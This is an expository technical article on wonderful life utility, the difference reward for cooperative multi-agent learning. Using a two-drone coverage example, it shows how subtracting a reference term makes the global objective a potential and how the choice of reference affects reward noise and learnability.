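# Wonderful life utility: rewarding each agent for the difference it makes to a shared goal

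## The problem of giving many agents one goal

Wonderful life utility is a rule for rewarding artificial agents, such as robots or learning programs, that work as a team toward one objective. Each agent receives the value of that objective minus what that value would have been if the agent had taken some fixed reference action instead, so the reward measures the difference the agent makes. Engineers who program groups of machines and researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn at once by trial and error, also call it the difference reward or the marginal contribution.

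The idea comes from NASA's Ames Research Center. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) likened the reward to how much the objective would have changed if the agent "had never existed". They took the name from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946), in which an angel shows a man what his town would have become without him. Among the first applications they and their colleagues tried was routing data packets through a network.

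### What the designer has to decide

A team has n agents. Agent i chooses only its own action, a_i, from a set of possible actions A_i. The agents' choices together form a joint action a, written (a_i, a_-i), where a_-i stands for the actions of everyone except agent i. The designer wants to make the global reward G high, where G is a function that gives every joint action a number.

Searching for the best joint action and telling each agent what to do is often impractical. Twenty agents with two actions each already have more than a million joint actions, and in many systems no central computer can reach every agent in time. Wolpert and Tumer had in mind constellations of satellites, vehicles exploring a planet, communication networks and power grids. Engineers usually model such a system as a whole and then tune the interactions by hand, which Wolpert and Tumer considered laborious and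 often brittle. They proposed to let every agent run its own learning algorithm on its own reward, u_i. The designer's remaining task is to choose the u_i.

*Distributed control and game design* (2019) calls this choice the utility design problem and requires that each reward depend only on information its agent can obtain. For example, a drone cannot follow a reward that depends on the position of another drone it cannot detect. Within that limit, the designer looks for rewards that lead the agents to settle on joint actions with a high G when each agent pursues its own reward.

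Governments and auctioneers deal with people who have their own goals and may misreport them, so economists design mechanisms that give people a reason to be honest. The designer of an artificial agent chooses its goals by setting its reward, and Wolpert and Tumer concluded that the problem needs no such mechanisms.

### Two drones and two sites

Suppose two drones must each choose one of two sites to survey. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4, and a site counts once however many drones cover it. Seaton and Brown (2021) study problems of this form in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*. Each agent picks one resource from those open to it, and G is the total value of the resources that at least one agent has picked. The drones do best by splitting up, which gives a G of 14. The table shows G for each joint action and what the drones would earn under two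 simple schemes.

| Drone 1, drone 2 | G | Equal split: pay to drones 1 and 2 | Team reward: pay to drones 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| A, B | 14 | 10 and 4 | 14 and 14 |
| B, A | 14 | 4 and 10 | 14 and 14 |
| B, B | 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |

Once the designer has fixed the rewards, the drones are playing a strategic game. Such a game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each, and a reward function u_i for each that depends on the joint action. A pure Nash equilibrium is a joint action a* from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its action alone. In symbols,

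u_i(a*_i, a*_-i) ≥ u_i(a_i, a*_-i) for every agent i and every action a_i in A_i.

"Pure" means that no agent picks its action at random. Agents that keep changing their actions to improve their own rewards can stop only at a pure equilibrium, so the quality of a reward scheme depends on the value of G at its equilibria.

Dividing each site's value equally among the drones that cover it doesn't lead them to maximize G, even though the division looks fair and the shares always add up to G. A drone earns more at A whatever the other does (5 against 4 if the other is at A, 10 against 2 if it is at B). This makes (A, A) the only equilibrium, with G at 10. The good joint actions, with one drone at each site, are unstable because the drone at B gains by moving to A.

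When a drone leaves B for A, G drops by 4, yet the drone's own reward rises by 1, because it takes 5 from the drone already there. In Wolpert and Tumer's account, rush-hour traffic has the same structure. If G is the sum of how well each driver does, any change that benefits every driver must raise G, but drivers who each try to get a quick journey still produce a jam.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves a closely related result for teams of language models. Several models each write an answer, a program called a router picks one, and only that answer earns a reward. If the whole reward goes to the model whose answer was picked, each model learns to increase its own reward, and its learning departs from the team's objective by exactly the reward it displaces from the other models. In one example, two models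 both have the right answer, and the router picks the first model's answer 80% of the time. The first model receives an average reward of 0.8, even though removing it would not reduce the team's reward.

### Paying every agent the global reward

The obvious fix is the team reward, which gives every agent the whole of G. With both drones at A, each receives 10 but would receive 14 if it alone moved to B, so (A, A) is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibria left are the two joint actions that split the drones. The team reward is aligned with G, meaning that when one agent changes its action alone, its reward rises if and only if G rises. Wolpert and Tumer call such a reward "factored".

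The scheme works with two drones but runs into trouble as the team grows. Wolpert and Tumer observed that so many other processes determine G in a large team that the effect of one agent's action on its own reward may be "swamped". They measured this with a ratio they called learnability, which is how much an agent's reward changes when its own action varies, divided by how much it changes when the other agents' actions vary. Under the team reward, this ratio is usually tiny in large teams, so an agent struggles to learn which actions are good. Even after learning, it struggles to decide what to do, because the value of each action depends so heavily on what the others choose. The team reward also requires someone to calculate G for the whole system and send it to every agent, which may be impossible without central communication.

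Suppose there are 100 such pairs of drones, each with its own two sites, and G is the total over all the pairs. While every drone is still choosing at random, a drone that picks A instead of B raises G by 3 on average, because its pair then yields 12 on average instead of 9. But the choices of the other 99 pairs make G vary with a standard deviation of about 41. The drone would need roughly 1,500 trials of each site for the difference of 3 to equal two standard errors. With only one pair, it would need about 13 trials of each site.

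*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) reports the same growth in a one-step game where each of N agents places one unit of demand on one of N resources, and all the agents share the cost of congestion. The variance of each agent's estimated policy gradient, which is the direction in which the agent adjusts its behaviour after a trial, was 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500. Learning with that many agents is still possible in principle because the estimate is right on average, but each adjustment needs more trials as the team grows to keep the error constant.

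The effect also appears in much smaller teams. Ben-Gal and Tong trained small language models on school mathematics problems, comparing the shared reward with one that subtracts an estimate of how the team would have done without the agent. For one role in the team, adjustments based on the shared reward were about 2.4 times as noisy as those based on the other reward with three agents, nearly 7 times with six and about 11 times with nine. They describe the shared reward as including every other agent's luck. The problem also arises when language models work in sequence and earn a single reward at the end. *COSAC* (2026) calls the division of credit in such teams underdetermined, because one number has to account for several contributions.

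Rewarding each drone with the full value of the site it picks, whoever else is there, removes the noise, because the other drone's choice no longer affects the reward. Seaton and Brown use this reward to model an agent whose radio has failed and which assumes that it is alone. But both drones now go to A, since A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. No reward that depends only on the drone's own action can be aligned. An aligned reward must favour B when the other drone is at A, and A when the other drone is at B. A reward that ignores the other drone ranks the sites the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Wolpert and Tumer make the general point that a designer usually cannot have both perfect alignment and perfect learnability.

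### Potential games

Alignment matters because of a class of games that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described in 1996. A strategic game is a potential game if there is a single function Φ of the joint action, the potential, that tracks every agent's incentive to change its action:

u_i(a'_i, a_-i) − u_i(a_i, a_-i) = Φ(a'_i, a_-i) − Φ(a_i, a_-i)

for every agent i, every two of its actions a_i and a'_i, and every a_-i. Whoever moves, the change in the mover's reward equals the change in Φ. The rewards themselves may differ widely from one agent to the next. In an ordinal potential game the two changes need only have the same sign, so to say that every agent's reward is aligned with G is to say that G is an ordinal potential.

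Many games have no potential. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so one of them can always gain by turning their coin over, and play cycles. A potential Φ rules out such cycles. If the game has finitely many agents and actions, Φ reaches its maximum at some joint action. No agent can raise its reward by changing only its own action there, because Φ would rise too, so that joint action is a pure Nash equilibrium.

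The same reasoning covers agents that start from a different joint action. Suppose they take turns, and each changes its action only when doing so raises its own reward. Every such change raises Φ, so no joint action can occur twice. Because there are finitely many joint actions, the changes must end, and they can end only at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its reward by changing its own action. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) presents both results for ordinal potentials, since the argument depends only on whether Φ rises or falls. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, rates this as the strongest convergence guarantee it can offer for agents that do not coordinate.

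The drones must take turns changing position. If both are at A under the team reward, either could raise G from 10 to 14 by going to B alone. If only one goes, they reach an optimum and the improvements stop. If both go at once, they arrive at (B, B), where G is 4 and either could raise it by going back to A alone. Drones that always react at the same moment will alternate between the two worst outcomes forever.

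A potential does not guarantee a good outcome either. Yildiz's examples include the prisoner's dilemma, whose potential is highest where both players defect. The equal split has the same problem. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) considers rewards that depend only on the value of the chosen site and the number of agents there, which include the equal split. Such rewards always produce a congestion game, and every congestion game has a potential. For the two drones, the potential is the sum, over the sites, of what the first drone to arrive would earn and what the second, if there is one, would earn. That gives 10 + 5 = 15 at (A, A), 10 + 4 = 14 when the drones split up, and 4 + 2 = 6 at (B, B). Each drone that moves to increase its own reward also increases the potential, so the drones end up at (A, A), although they would cover more total value by splitting up.

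The designer therefore needs a game whose potential is G itself. The team reward trivially provides one, with Φ = G, and wonderful life utility does too. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that alignment gives no reason to prefer one to the other, so the choice has to rest on something else, such as learnability. In the fleet of 100 pairs, the difference in learnability is large. The other 99 pairs add the same amount to G whether or not a given drone takes its reference action, so the subtraction removes their contribution and its noise from that drone's reward. This complete cancellation depends on G being a sum of separate parts. Yang and Liu maintain that in methods of this type, including marginal contributions, the noise from other agents still grows with team size.

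## The definition, and the proof that it gives a potential game

To use wonderful life utility, the designer picks a reference action c_i for each agent i and keeps it fixed. At a joint action a, the agent then receives

u_i(a) = G(a) − G(c_i, a_-i).

In the subtracted term, agent i takes its reference action and all the others do exactly what they did.

Calculating agent i's reward requires knowing what the agents did and being able to evaluate G at one other joint action, (c_i, a_-i), but it doesn't require predicting how the other agents would have responded to the substitution. Wolpert and Tumer call the substitution purely "fictional" because this joint action never has to occur and need not even be possible. The reference action c_i can therefore lie outside the agent's own set A_i. Smyrnakis and Veres (2018), in *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams*, explain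 that the formula needs a reference action because a strategic game has no action that stands for doing nothing, so the designer has to supply a substitute. The choice of c_i affects how easily the agents learn, but not whether G is a potential.

For the two drones, with site A worth 10 and site B worth 4, let the reference action be absence.

| Drone 1, drone 2 | G | G without drone 1 | Reward of drone 1 | G without drone 2 | Reward of drone 2 |
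|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A, B | 14 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| B, A | 14 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| B, B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A drone earns 10 if it is alone at A and 4 if it is alone at B. It earns nothing if the other drone is at the same site, because the team would have covered that site without it.

The table also shows that when one drone moves alone, its reward changes by the same amount as G. If a drone moves from A to B while the other is at A, G rises from 10 to 14 and the mover's reward rises from 0 to 4, so both go up by 4. If the other drone is at B, the same move lowers G from 14 to 4 and the mover's reward from 10 to 0, so both go down by 10. The drones are interchangeable, so these two moves and their reversals cover every change that one drone can make alone.

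### Why the subtracted term cancels

The match does not depend on the numbers in the example. Take any agent i, hold the others at a_-i, and let agent i switch from a_i to a'_i. Its reward changes by

u_i(a'_i, a_-i) − u_i(a_i, a_-i)

= [G(a'_i, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)] − [G(a_i, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)]

= G(a'_i, a_-i) − G(a_i, a_-i).

The term G(c_i, a_-i) is the same before and after the switch, because c_i is fixed and the other agents have not moved. It therefore cancels, leaving the change in agent i's utility equal to the change in G. Since this holds for every agent, every pair of its actions and every a_-i, this is a potential game with potential G. G is an *exact* potential because the two changes are equal in size as well as in sign.

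The proof assumes nothing about the shape of G or the number of agents, and each agent may have a different reference action. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* stated in 2001 that the reward is aligned whatever reference action the designer chooses. Garrido-Merchán gave a fuller version in November 2026, adding that the game has the same pure Nash equilibria and the same better-reply graph as the game with the team reward. That graph has a point for every joint action and an arrow wherever one agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action.

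### Every reward scheme that has G as its exact potential

The cancellation needs only one property of the subtracted term, which is that agent i's own action does not enter it. Any other term with that property would cancel too. This leads to a general result: G is an exact potential if and only if each agent's reward has the form

u_i(a) = G(a) + h_i(a_-i)

for some function h_i of the other agents' actions.

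If the rewards have this form, h_i(a_-i) cancels when agent i moves alone, just as G(c_i, a_-i) did. For the converse, suppose that G is an exact potential. Then

u_i(a'_i, a_-i) − u_i(a_i, a_-i) = G(a'_i, a_-i) − G(a_i, a_-i),

and moving the terms around gives

u_i(a'_i, a_-i) − G(a'_i, a_-i) = u_i(a_i, a_-i) − G(a_i, a_-i).

The difference between the agent's reward and G therefore depends only on a_-i, so it is the required function h_i. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives this as an equivalent definition of potential games in general: each agent's payoff is a term common to all agents plus a term that depends only on its opponents' behaviour.

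This result lets us test any proposed reward by checking whether the gap between it and G depends on the agent's own choice. Under the equal split, with drone 2 at A, drone 1 earns 5 at A, 5 less than G, and 4 at B, 10 less than G. The gap changes with drone 1's choice, so G is not an exact potential for that scheme. Sandholm notes that a game's potential is unique apart from an added constant. The equal split has a potential with values of 15, 14 and 6, which cannot be turned into G's values of 10, 14 and 4 by adding a constant.

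A designer who wants G as an exact potential can therefore choose only the functions h_i. The team reward sets them all to zero. Wonderful life utility sets h_i(a_-i) = −G(c_i, a_-i), which for drone 1 is −10 when drone 2 is at A and −4 when drone 2 is at B.

The same form appears in economics, in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, where each bidder pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items and three bidders. The first bidder values one item at 6, the second values the other item at 5, and the third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at 0. The best allocation serves the first two bidders and is worth 11. Without the first bidder, the best allocation would give the pair to the third and be worth 9, while in the actual allocation the other bidders get 5. The others lose 4 because the first bidder takes part, so that is the price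 it has to pay. It values its item at 6 and comes out 2 ahead, which is also how much its presence raises the total value, from 9 to 11.

This payment and wonderful life utility subtract different terms, although Garrido-Merchán treats them as the same formula with absence as the reference. The auction subtracts 9, the most that the others could achieve after reorganising. Wonderful life utility leaves the others where they are, so it would subtract 5 and give the first bidder 6. The auction cannot subtract the 5, because the first bidder's own bid influences who gets what and therefore how much value the others receive. It can subtract the 9, which depends only on the other bids. Both incentives work because the agent cannot affect the subtracted term.

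### Same equilibria, different rewards

When each agent i's reward has the form G + h_i, the term h_i(a*_-i) stays the same if agent i alone changes its action from the joint action a*. So a* is a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when no single agent can raise G by changing its action. This holds for the team reward, for wonderful life utility with any reference actions, and for every other choice of h_i. For the drones, the equilibria are again the two joint actions that put one drone at each site.

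The agreement also holds when an agent is uncertain about what the others will do. Suppose drone 1 believes that drone 2 will be at A with probability 0.8. The expected value of G is 10.8 if drone 1 picks A and 12 if it picks B. Drone 1's expected wonderful life utility is 2 at A and 3.2 at B. Both are 1.2 higher at B, because h_i adds the same expected amount to each of the drone's options.

The reward schemes differ in how much an agent's reward varies when the other agents act. In Wolpert and Tumer's learnability ratio, the designer's choice of h_i affects only the response to the other agents' actions, not the response to the agent's own. The h_i term cancels much of the variation caused by the other agents if it is chosen well, and adds to it if chosen badly.

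Even when G is a potential, one agent can also lower another's reward by raising its own. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* notes that alignment does not restrict such side effects. Suppose that a second drone at A now adds 2 to the site's value, perhaps by photographing it from another angle. Drone 2 is at A, and drone 1 is at a third site worth 1. If drone 1 moves to A, G rises from 11 to 12 and drone 1's reward rises from 1 to 2. Drone 2's reward falls from 10 to 2, because A would still be worth 10 without it. The designer has no reason to object, since the rewards exist only to guide the drones and the team is better off.

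### Aligned rewards that are not exact

An aligned reward needs only to rise and fall when G does, so more rewards qualify than those of the form G + h_i. Wolpert and Tumer identified all of them in 1999. Their theorem covers systems that change over time, but for a single joint decision it says that agent i's reward is aligned if and only if

u_i(a) = f_i(G(a), a_-i),

where f_i increases with G whenever the other agents' actions stay fixed. The function may be different for each a_-i.

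One direction is immediate, because with a_-i fixed, any change by agent i that raises G also raises f_i, and any change that lowers G also lowers f_i. For the other direction, suppose that the reward is aligned and that two of agent i's actions give the same G against the same a_-i. They must also give the same reward, since otherwise switching to the action with the higher reward would raise the reward without raising G. So G and a_-i determine the agent's reward, and because the reward is aligned, it must increase with G when a_-i is fixed.

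Wonderful life utility sets f_i to G minus a number that depends on a_-i. The designer could also reward an agent with the cube of G, or with G multiplied by a positive factor that depends on what the others do. G is still an ordinal potential in all these cases. Garrido-Merchán also lists an intermediate type, the weighted potential, in which the change in an agent's utility is the change in the potential multiplied by a fixed positive factor specific to that agent. An example is a team in which one agent receives G and another receives 2G.

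Alignment is useful even for learners that never find their best action. Wolpert and Tumer rate an agent's choice by the fraction of its possible actions that would have done no better, a measure they call intelligence. An aligned reward gives the same fraction as G. If a drone picks the third best of ten sites for its own reward, it has also picked the third best for the team, given where the other drones are.

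Some games have an ordinal potential but no exact one. For example, suppose drone 2 receives G, while drone 1 receives G when drone 2 is at A and twice G when drone 2 is at B. Both rewards are aligned. Sandholm describes Monderer and Shapley's test for whether a game has an exact potential. Two agents take turns changing their actions until, after four moves, they are back where they started. In an exact potential game, the movers' gains and losses around every such loop add up to zero.

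Both drones start at A. Drone 1 moves to B and gains 4, and drone 2 then moves to B and loses 10. Drone 1 returns to A and gains 20, as its reward rises from 8 to 28. Drone 2 also returns to A and loses 4. These changes in reward sum to 10 rather than 0, so neither G nor any other function is an exact potential for this game. Under wonderful life utility, the changes for the same four moves sum to 4 − 10 + 10 − 4 = 0.

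An ordinal potential guarantees that agents who take turns improving their rewards will reach a pure equilibrium, but an exact potential matters when agents weigh uncertain outcomes. Suppose again that drone 1 expects drone 2 to be at A with probability 0.8. Under the doubled reward, drone 1 expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 28 = 13.6 from A and 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 8 = 12.8 from B. It therefore picks A, even though the expected value of G is higher at B (12, compared with 10.8 at A). For each location of drone 2, the reward ranks A and B in the same order as G does, but it gives too much weight to the case where drone 2 is at B. Rewards of the form G + h_i cannot cause this error, because when agent i changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as G.

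### Two confusing statements in the literature

In their 1999 survey and in *Optimal Payoff Functions*, Wolpert and Tumer use "exact potential game" as another name for a team game, in which every agent receives G. *Optimal Payoff Functions* adds that this approach scales extremely poorly to large problems. Under the standard definition, wonderful life utility also produces an exact potential game, with the same potential as the team game, so that property does not explain the poor scaling. The team game scales poorly because it sets h_i to zero, which leaves all the noise from the other agents in the reward.

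The other problem is in the definition that Smyrnakis and Veres print. The condition should cover changes by one agent alone, but their equation lets the other agents' actions change as well. It reads

u_i(a'_i, a'_-i) − u_i(a_i, a_-i) = Φ(a'_i, a'_-i) − Φ(a_i, a_-i)

for any two joint actions. Wonderful life utility does not satisfy this with Φ = G. If both drones move from B to A, G rises from 4 to 10, but each drone's reward is 0 before and after. The same move violates their condition for ordinal potential games, since G rises and neither reward does.

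Taken literally, the printed equation requires u_i − Φ to be the same at every joint action. Every agent would then receive Φ plus a constant, which is equivalent to the team reward. So the equation allows only the games to which Wolpert and Tumer restrict the term. This looks like a notation error, because Smyrnakis and Veres later describe equilibria using a "unilateral change of action". It doesn't affect their own robots, which all share the same global reward. Smyrnakis (2018), in *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter*, gives the correct condition, with the other agents' actions the same on both sides, and concludes that wonderful life utility makes the global reward a potential.

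### What the theorem leaves open

A game can have several equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with two agents that each choose between actions 0 and 1.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

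Agent 1 always receives the potential plus 2. Agent 2 receives the potential plus 2 when agent 1 plays 0, and the potential plus 1 when agent 1 plays 1. The rewards therefore have the required form, and the equilibria are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the agents start at (0, 0), where either could gain by switching to action 1. If agent 1 switches first, they stop at (1, 0), where the potential is 3. If agent 2 switches first, they stop at (0, 1), where the potential is 2. As Garrido-Merchán points out, the agents are guaranteed to converge, but not to a particular equilibrium.

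The theorem gives no useful estimate of speed either. Improving moves never lead back to an earlier joint action, so there are fewer of them than there are joint actions, but even 20 agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions. Besides turn-taking, the argument assumes that the agents can tell which changes would raise their rewards, whereas a learning agent has to estimate this from experience. It also covers only a single joint decision. If an agent's action affects what the others do later, their actions don't stay fixed when it changes its own, and the designer has to define the subtracted term more broadly for the cancellation to hold.

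The theorem also does not limit how bad an equilibrium can be. Suppose G takes the values in the last column of the table, except that it is 300 instead of 3 at (1, 0). The joint action (0, 1) is still an equilibrium, with G at 2, because either agent would lower G by switching alone. Both agents would have to switch together to reach 300. To guarantee that every equilibrium is reasonably good, we need some further assumption about G, such as diminishing returns from adding agents.

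## Choosing the reference action

Neither drone can choose to do nothing, and neither can the agents in the bar problem, a test case that Wolpert and Tumer often used. Each agent must pick one of seven nights to visit a bar, and G falls when a night is too empty or too crowded. The designer therefore has to supply a reference action, which could be an invented absence, an action from the agent's own list, or an average of several actions. The choice affects how noisy the rewards are and how much someone must know to calculate them.

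### Why the equilibria stay the same

Changing the reference action changes only h_i, the part of the reward that agent i's own action cannot affect, so the improving moves and the equilibria stay the same. This holds even if the reference depends on what the other agents do, comes from a random draw or is a weighted average, as long as agent i's action doesn't influence it. Wolpert and Tumer worked through the algebra for the bar problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* and showed that the reward ranks any two nights in the same order as G, whatever the reference and the others' attendance.

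If the agent's action does influence the reference, the reward can favor an action that is worse for the team. Suppose there is a third site, C, worth 3, and the reference action is B for a drone at A, C for a drone at B, and A for a drone at C. When drone 2 is at A, G is 10, 14 or 13 depending on whether drone 1 goes to A, B or C. Drone 1's reward is 10 − 14 = −4 at A, 14 − 13 = 1 at B and 13 − 10 = 3 at C. It therefore goes to C, although G would be higher if it went to B, so the best joint action is no longer an equilibrium. This happens because B is compared with C, which is worth nearly as much, while C is compared with A, where a second drone adds nothing.

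### What can replace the agent's action

Using absence as the reference action is the most literal reading of the name "wonderful life". Wolpert and Tumer relate this choice to the economists' practice of making each participant bear the costs and benefits it causes for others. Even when an agent isn't allowed to be absent, the value G would have without that agent is often obvious, as it is for the drones.

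In their early work, Wolpert and Tumer set the reference to a vector of zeros. In the bar problem, this represents absence, since the agent attends on none of the seven nights. But the meaning of zero depends on how the designer encodes the actions. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated people who each use three of four music formats, and encoded each choice as the format left out. A vector of zeros then leaves nothing out, so it represents a person who uses all four. This reference gave better results than absence, which here means using no format.

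If the reference action c_i is a real action from the agent's list, such as "go to A", the agents could take the joint action (c_i, a_-i), so a simulator built for the system can evaluate it without new assumptions.

The designer can also use an average move that no agent could make. In the bar problem, this is one-seventh of a visit on every night. For a drone, it is half a drone at each site, and the designer must decide what value G then takes. If half a drone earns half the value of a site that nobody else covers, G is 12 when the other drone is at A and 9 when it is at B. If any presence covers a site, G is 14 in both cases. If only a whole drone counts, the average move has the same effect as the drone being absent. In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) treats the freedom to choose G for impossible joint actions as an advantage, because the designer can pick values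 that make the reward easier to learn from.

The last candidate averages the values of G instead of averaging the actions:

u_i(a) = G(a) − Σ_b f_i(b) G(b, a_-i).

The sum runs over all of agent i's actions b, and the weights f_i(b) add up to 1. Wolpert and Tumer call this the aristocrat utility because it measures how much better the agent's actual action does than its average one. As Wolpert points out, a single reference action is the special case in which one action has all the weight.

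With equal weights, the subtracted term for a drone is (10 + 14)/2 = 12 when the other drone is at A and (14 + 4)/2 = 9 when it is at B. The half-and-half drone gave the same values under the first rule. Tumer and Wolpert explain in *A Survey of Collectives* that the average move reproduces the aristocrat utility exactly only if the expected value of G equals G at the expected joint move. They expect it to be a good approximation for other smooth functions G.

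### Measuring the noise

To compare the candidates, the designer needs a more precise version of learnability than the ratio in Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 survey. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define it for two actions of agent i, a_i and a'_i. In this report's notation, it is

|E[u_i | a_i] − E[u_i | a'_i]| / √( Σ_b f_i(b) Var[u_i | b] ).

The expectations and variances reflect the agent's uncertainty about the other agents. The numerator is the signal, the difference in average reward between the two actions. The denominator is the noise, or how much the reward varies with the other agents' behaviour when the agent's own action is fixed.

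In *Optimal Payoff Functions*, Wolpert and Tumer use the inverse idea, opacity. It is the change in reward when the others' actions vary, divided by the change when the agent's own action varies, averaged over possible situations. An opaque reward depends mostly on what other agents do. Low opacity is necessary but not sufficient for an agent to choose well reliably.

Changing the reference action doesn't affect the signal, so we only need to compare the noise. We measure the noise by finding, for each of a drone's actions, the difference between its reward when its teammate is at A and its reward when the teammate is at B, then adding the squares of these differences. The table lists each pair of rewards in that order.

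| What the designer subtracts | Rewards at A | Rewards at B | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (team reward) | 10, 14 | 14, 4 | 16 + 100 = 116 |
| G with the drone absent | 0, 10 | 4, 0 | 100 + 16 = 116 |
| G with the drone at A | 0, 0 | 4, −10 | 0 + 196 = 196 |
| G with the drone at B | −4, 10 | 0, 0 | 196 + 0 = 196 |
| Average of G over A and B | −2, 5 | 2, −5 | 49 + 49 = 98 |

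The equilibria are the same in every row, but the noise differs by a factor of two. Using absence as the reference is no better than the team reward here, and using A or B is considerably worse.

If the teammate is equally likely to be at either site, A is better than B by 3 on average under all five schemes. For this difference to equal two standard errors, a drone needs about 13 trials of each site with the team reward or absence (learnability 0.79), about 22 with A or B as the reference (0.61), and about 11 with the average (0.86).

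The reference matters less in the fleet of 100 independent pairs, where the team reward also includes the noise from the other 99 pairs. With the drone's own site fixed, the team reward has a variance of about 1,670. Using A as the reference lowers this to 24.5, because the subtraction removes everything that happens in the other pairs, and using the average lowers it to 12.25. Subtracting any term that contains the same outside noise gives most of this reduction.

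Some reference actions don't remove that noise. Suppose the reference action is to send a signal that grounds the entire fleet. G is then zero whatever the other drones do, so subtracting it changes nothing and each drone receives the team reward. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that the noise mostly cancels when substituting the reference action changes only a small part of the system, because G then depends on the other agents in much the same way before and after.

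### Why the average is the least noisy

The average gives the lowest noise in the table, and no other subtraction could give less. Any reward that has G as its exact potential has the form u_i = G + h_i, where h_i depends only on the others' actions. If the others choose independently of agent i, h_i adds the same expected amount to each of agent i's actions, so it cancels in the numerator of learnability. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* likewise notes that wonderful life utility and the global objective have identical numerators but very different denominators. The best h_i is therefore the one that minimizes the denominator.

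Let Ḡ(a_-i) be the average of G over agent i's actions with weights f_i, holding the others at a_-i. The reward splits into two parts:

u_i(a) = [G(a) − Ḡ(a_-i)] + [Ḡ(a_-i) + h_i(a_-i)].

The first part says how much better or worse agent i's action is than its average action. Whatever the others do, this part averages to zero over agent i's actions. As a result, its covariance with the second part also averages to zero, and the total noise is

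average variance of (G − Ḡ) + variance of (Ḡ + h_i).

The designer cannot change the first term. The second term cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when h_i equals −Ḡ plus a constant. This choice gives the aristocrat utility plus a constant. Wolpert proves a more general version, in which the designer first transforms G and then subtracts the average of the transformed values.

The numbers in the table follow this formula. The part the designer cannot remove adds 98 to every row. For the team reward, Ḡ + h_i is 12 or 9 depending on the teammate, a gap of 3. This adds 3² for each of the drone's two actions, bringing the total to 98 + 18 = 116. Absence leaves 12 − 10 = 2 or 9 − 4 = 5, also a gap of 3, but in the other direction. The average would thus be halfway between subtracting nothing and subtracting G without the drone. References A and B each leave a gap of 7, which adds another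 98.

The result holds only for rewards of the form G + h_i. Wolpert notes that other aligned rewards can have higher learnability than the aristocrat utility. For example, one such reward doubles G whenever the teammate is at B, then subtracts the drone's average. With the teammate equally likely to be at either site, learnability rises from 0.86 to 1.33. But this reward is a version of the distorted reward from the previous section, and it can still lead a drone to choose A when B is better for G.

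The best subtraction also depends on how noise is measured. Many learning programs adjust their behaviour using an estimated policy gradient, and lowering the variance of the reward does not always lower the variance of that estimate. *ABC* (2026) shows this for a single agent that chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Subtracting the exact expected reward increases the variance of the gradient estimate once the agent picks the better action more than two-thirds of the time. At 90%, by the paper's formulas, the variance is 64 times as high as with no subtraction.

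Higher learnability also doesn't guarantee that every learning algorithm will make better choices. Wolpert assumes that an agent chooses the better of two actions more reliably when their reward distributions are further apart, which is plausible but depends on the algorithm. He warns that the aristocrat utility can do worse than the team reward when his conditions fail badly.

The scale of the rewards also matters, because many learning algorithms respond to the absolute size of differences between rewards. Doubling a reward doubles both signal and noise, so learnability stays the same, but the agents may behave differently. In the bar problem, agents choose at random but favour actions with higher estimated rewards, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly. At a low temperature, even a small difference has a large effect. Wolpert and Tumer found in *Optimal Reward Functions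 in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.02 for versions of wonderful life utility and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the team reward. A designer who changes the reward without adjusting the learning algorithm may therefore see little improvement, and Wolpert cautions that performance can fall substantially.

### An average that changes as the agent learns

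The weights f_i should reflect how often the agent takes each action, since noise matters most for frequent actions. But once the designer bases the agent's reward on its average action, the agent learns to behave differently, and the average is out of date. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem.

Suppose drone 2 is at A 80% of the time, and drone 1 starts by choosing each site half the time. The designer subtracts the average G, which is 12 when drone 2 is at A and 9 when it is at B. Drone 1 learns that B is usually better and soon chooses it 90% of the time. The average G is now 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 when drone 2 is at A, and 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 when drone 2 is at B.

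The ranking of the references also changes. Weighting the squared gaps by how often drone 1 visits each site gives 17.6 for the updated average, 19.6 for B, 24.4 for absence, 49 for the old average and 91.6 for the team reward. B was one of the worst references for an undecided drone, but it is nearly the best for a drone that almost always goes there, because comparing with B gives a steady reward of zero for the drone's usual choice and adds noise only on its rare visits to A.

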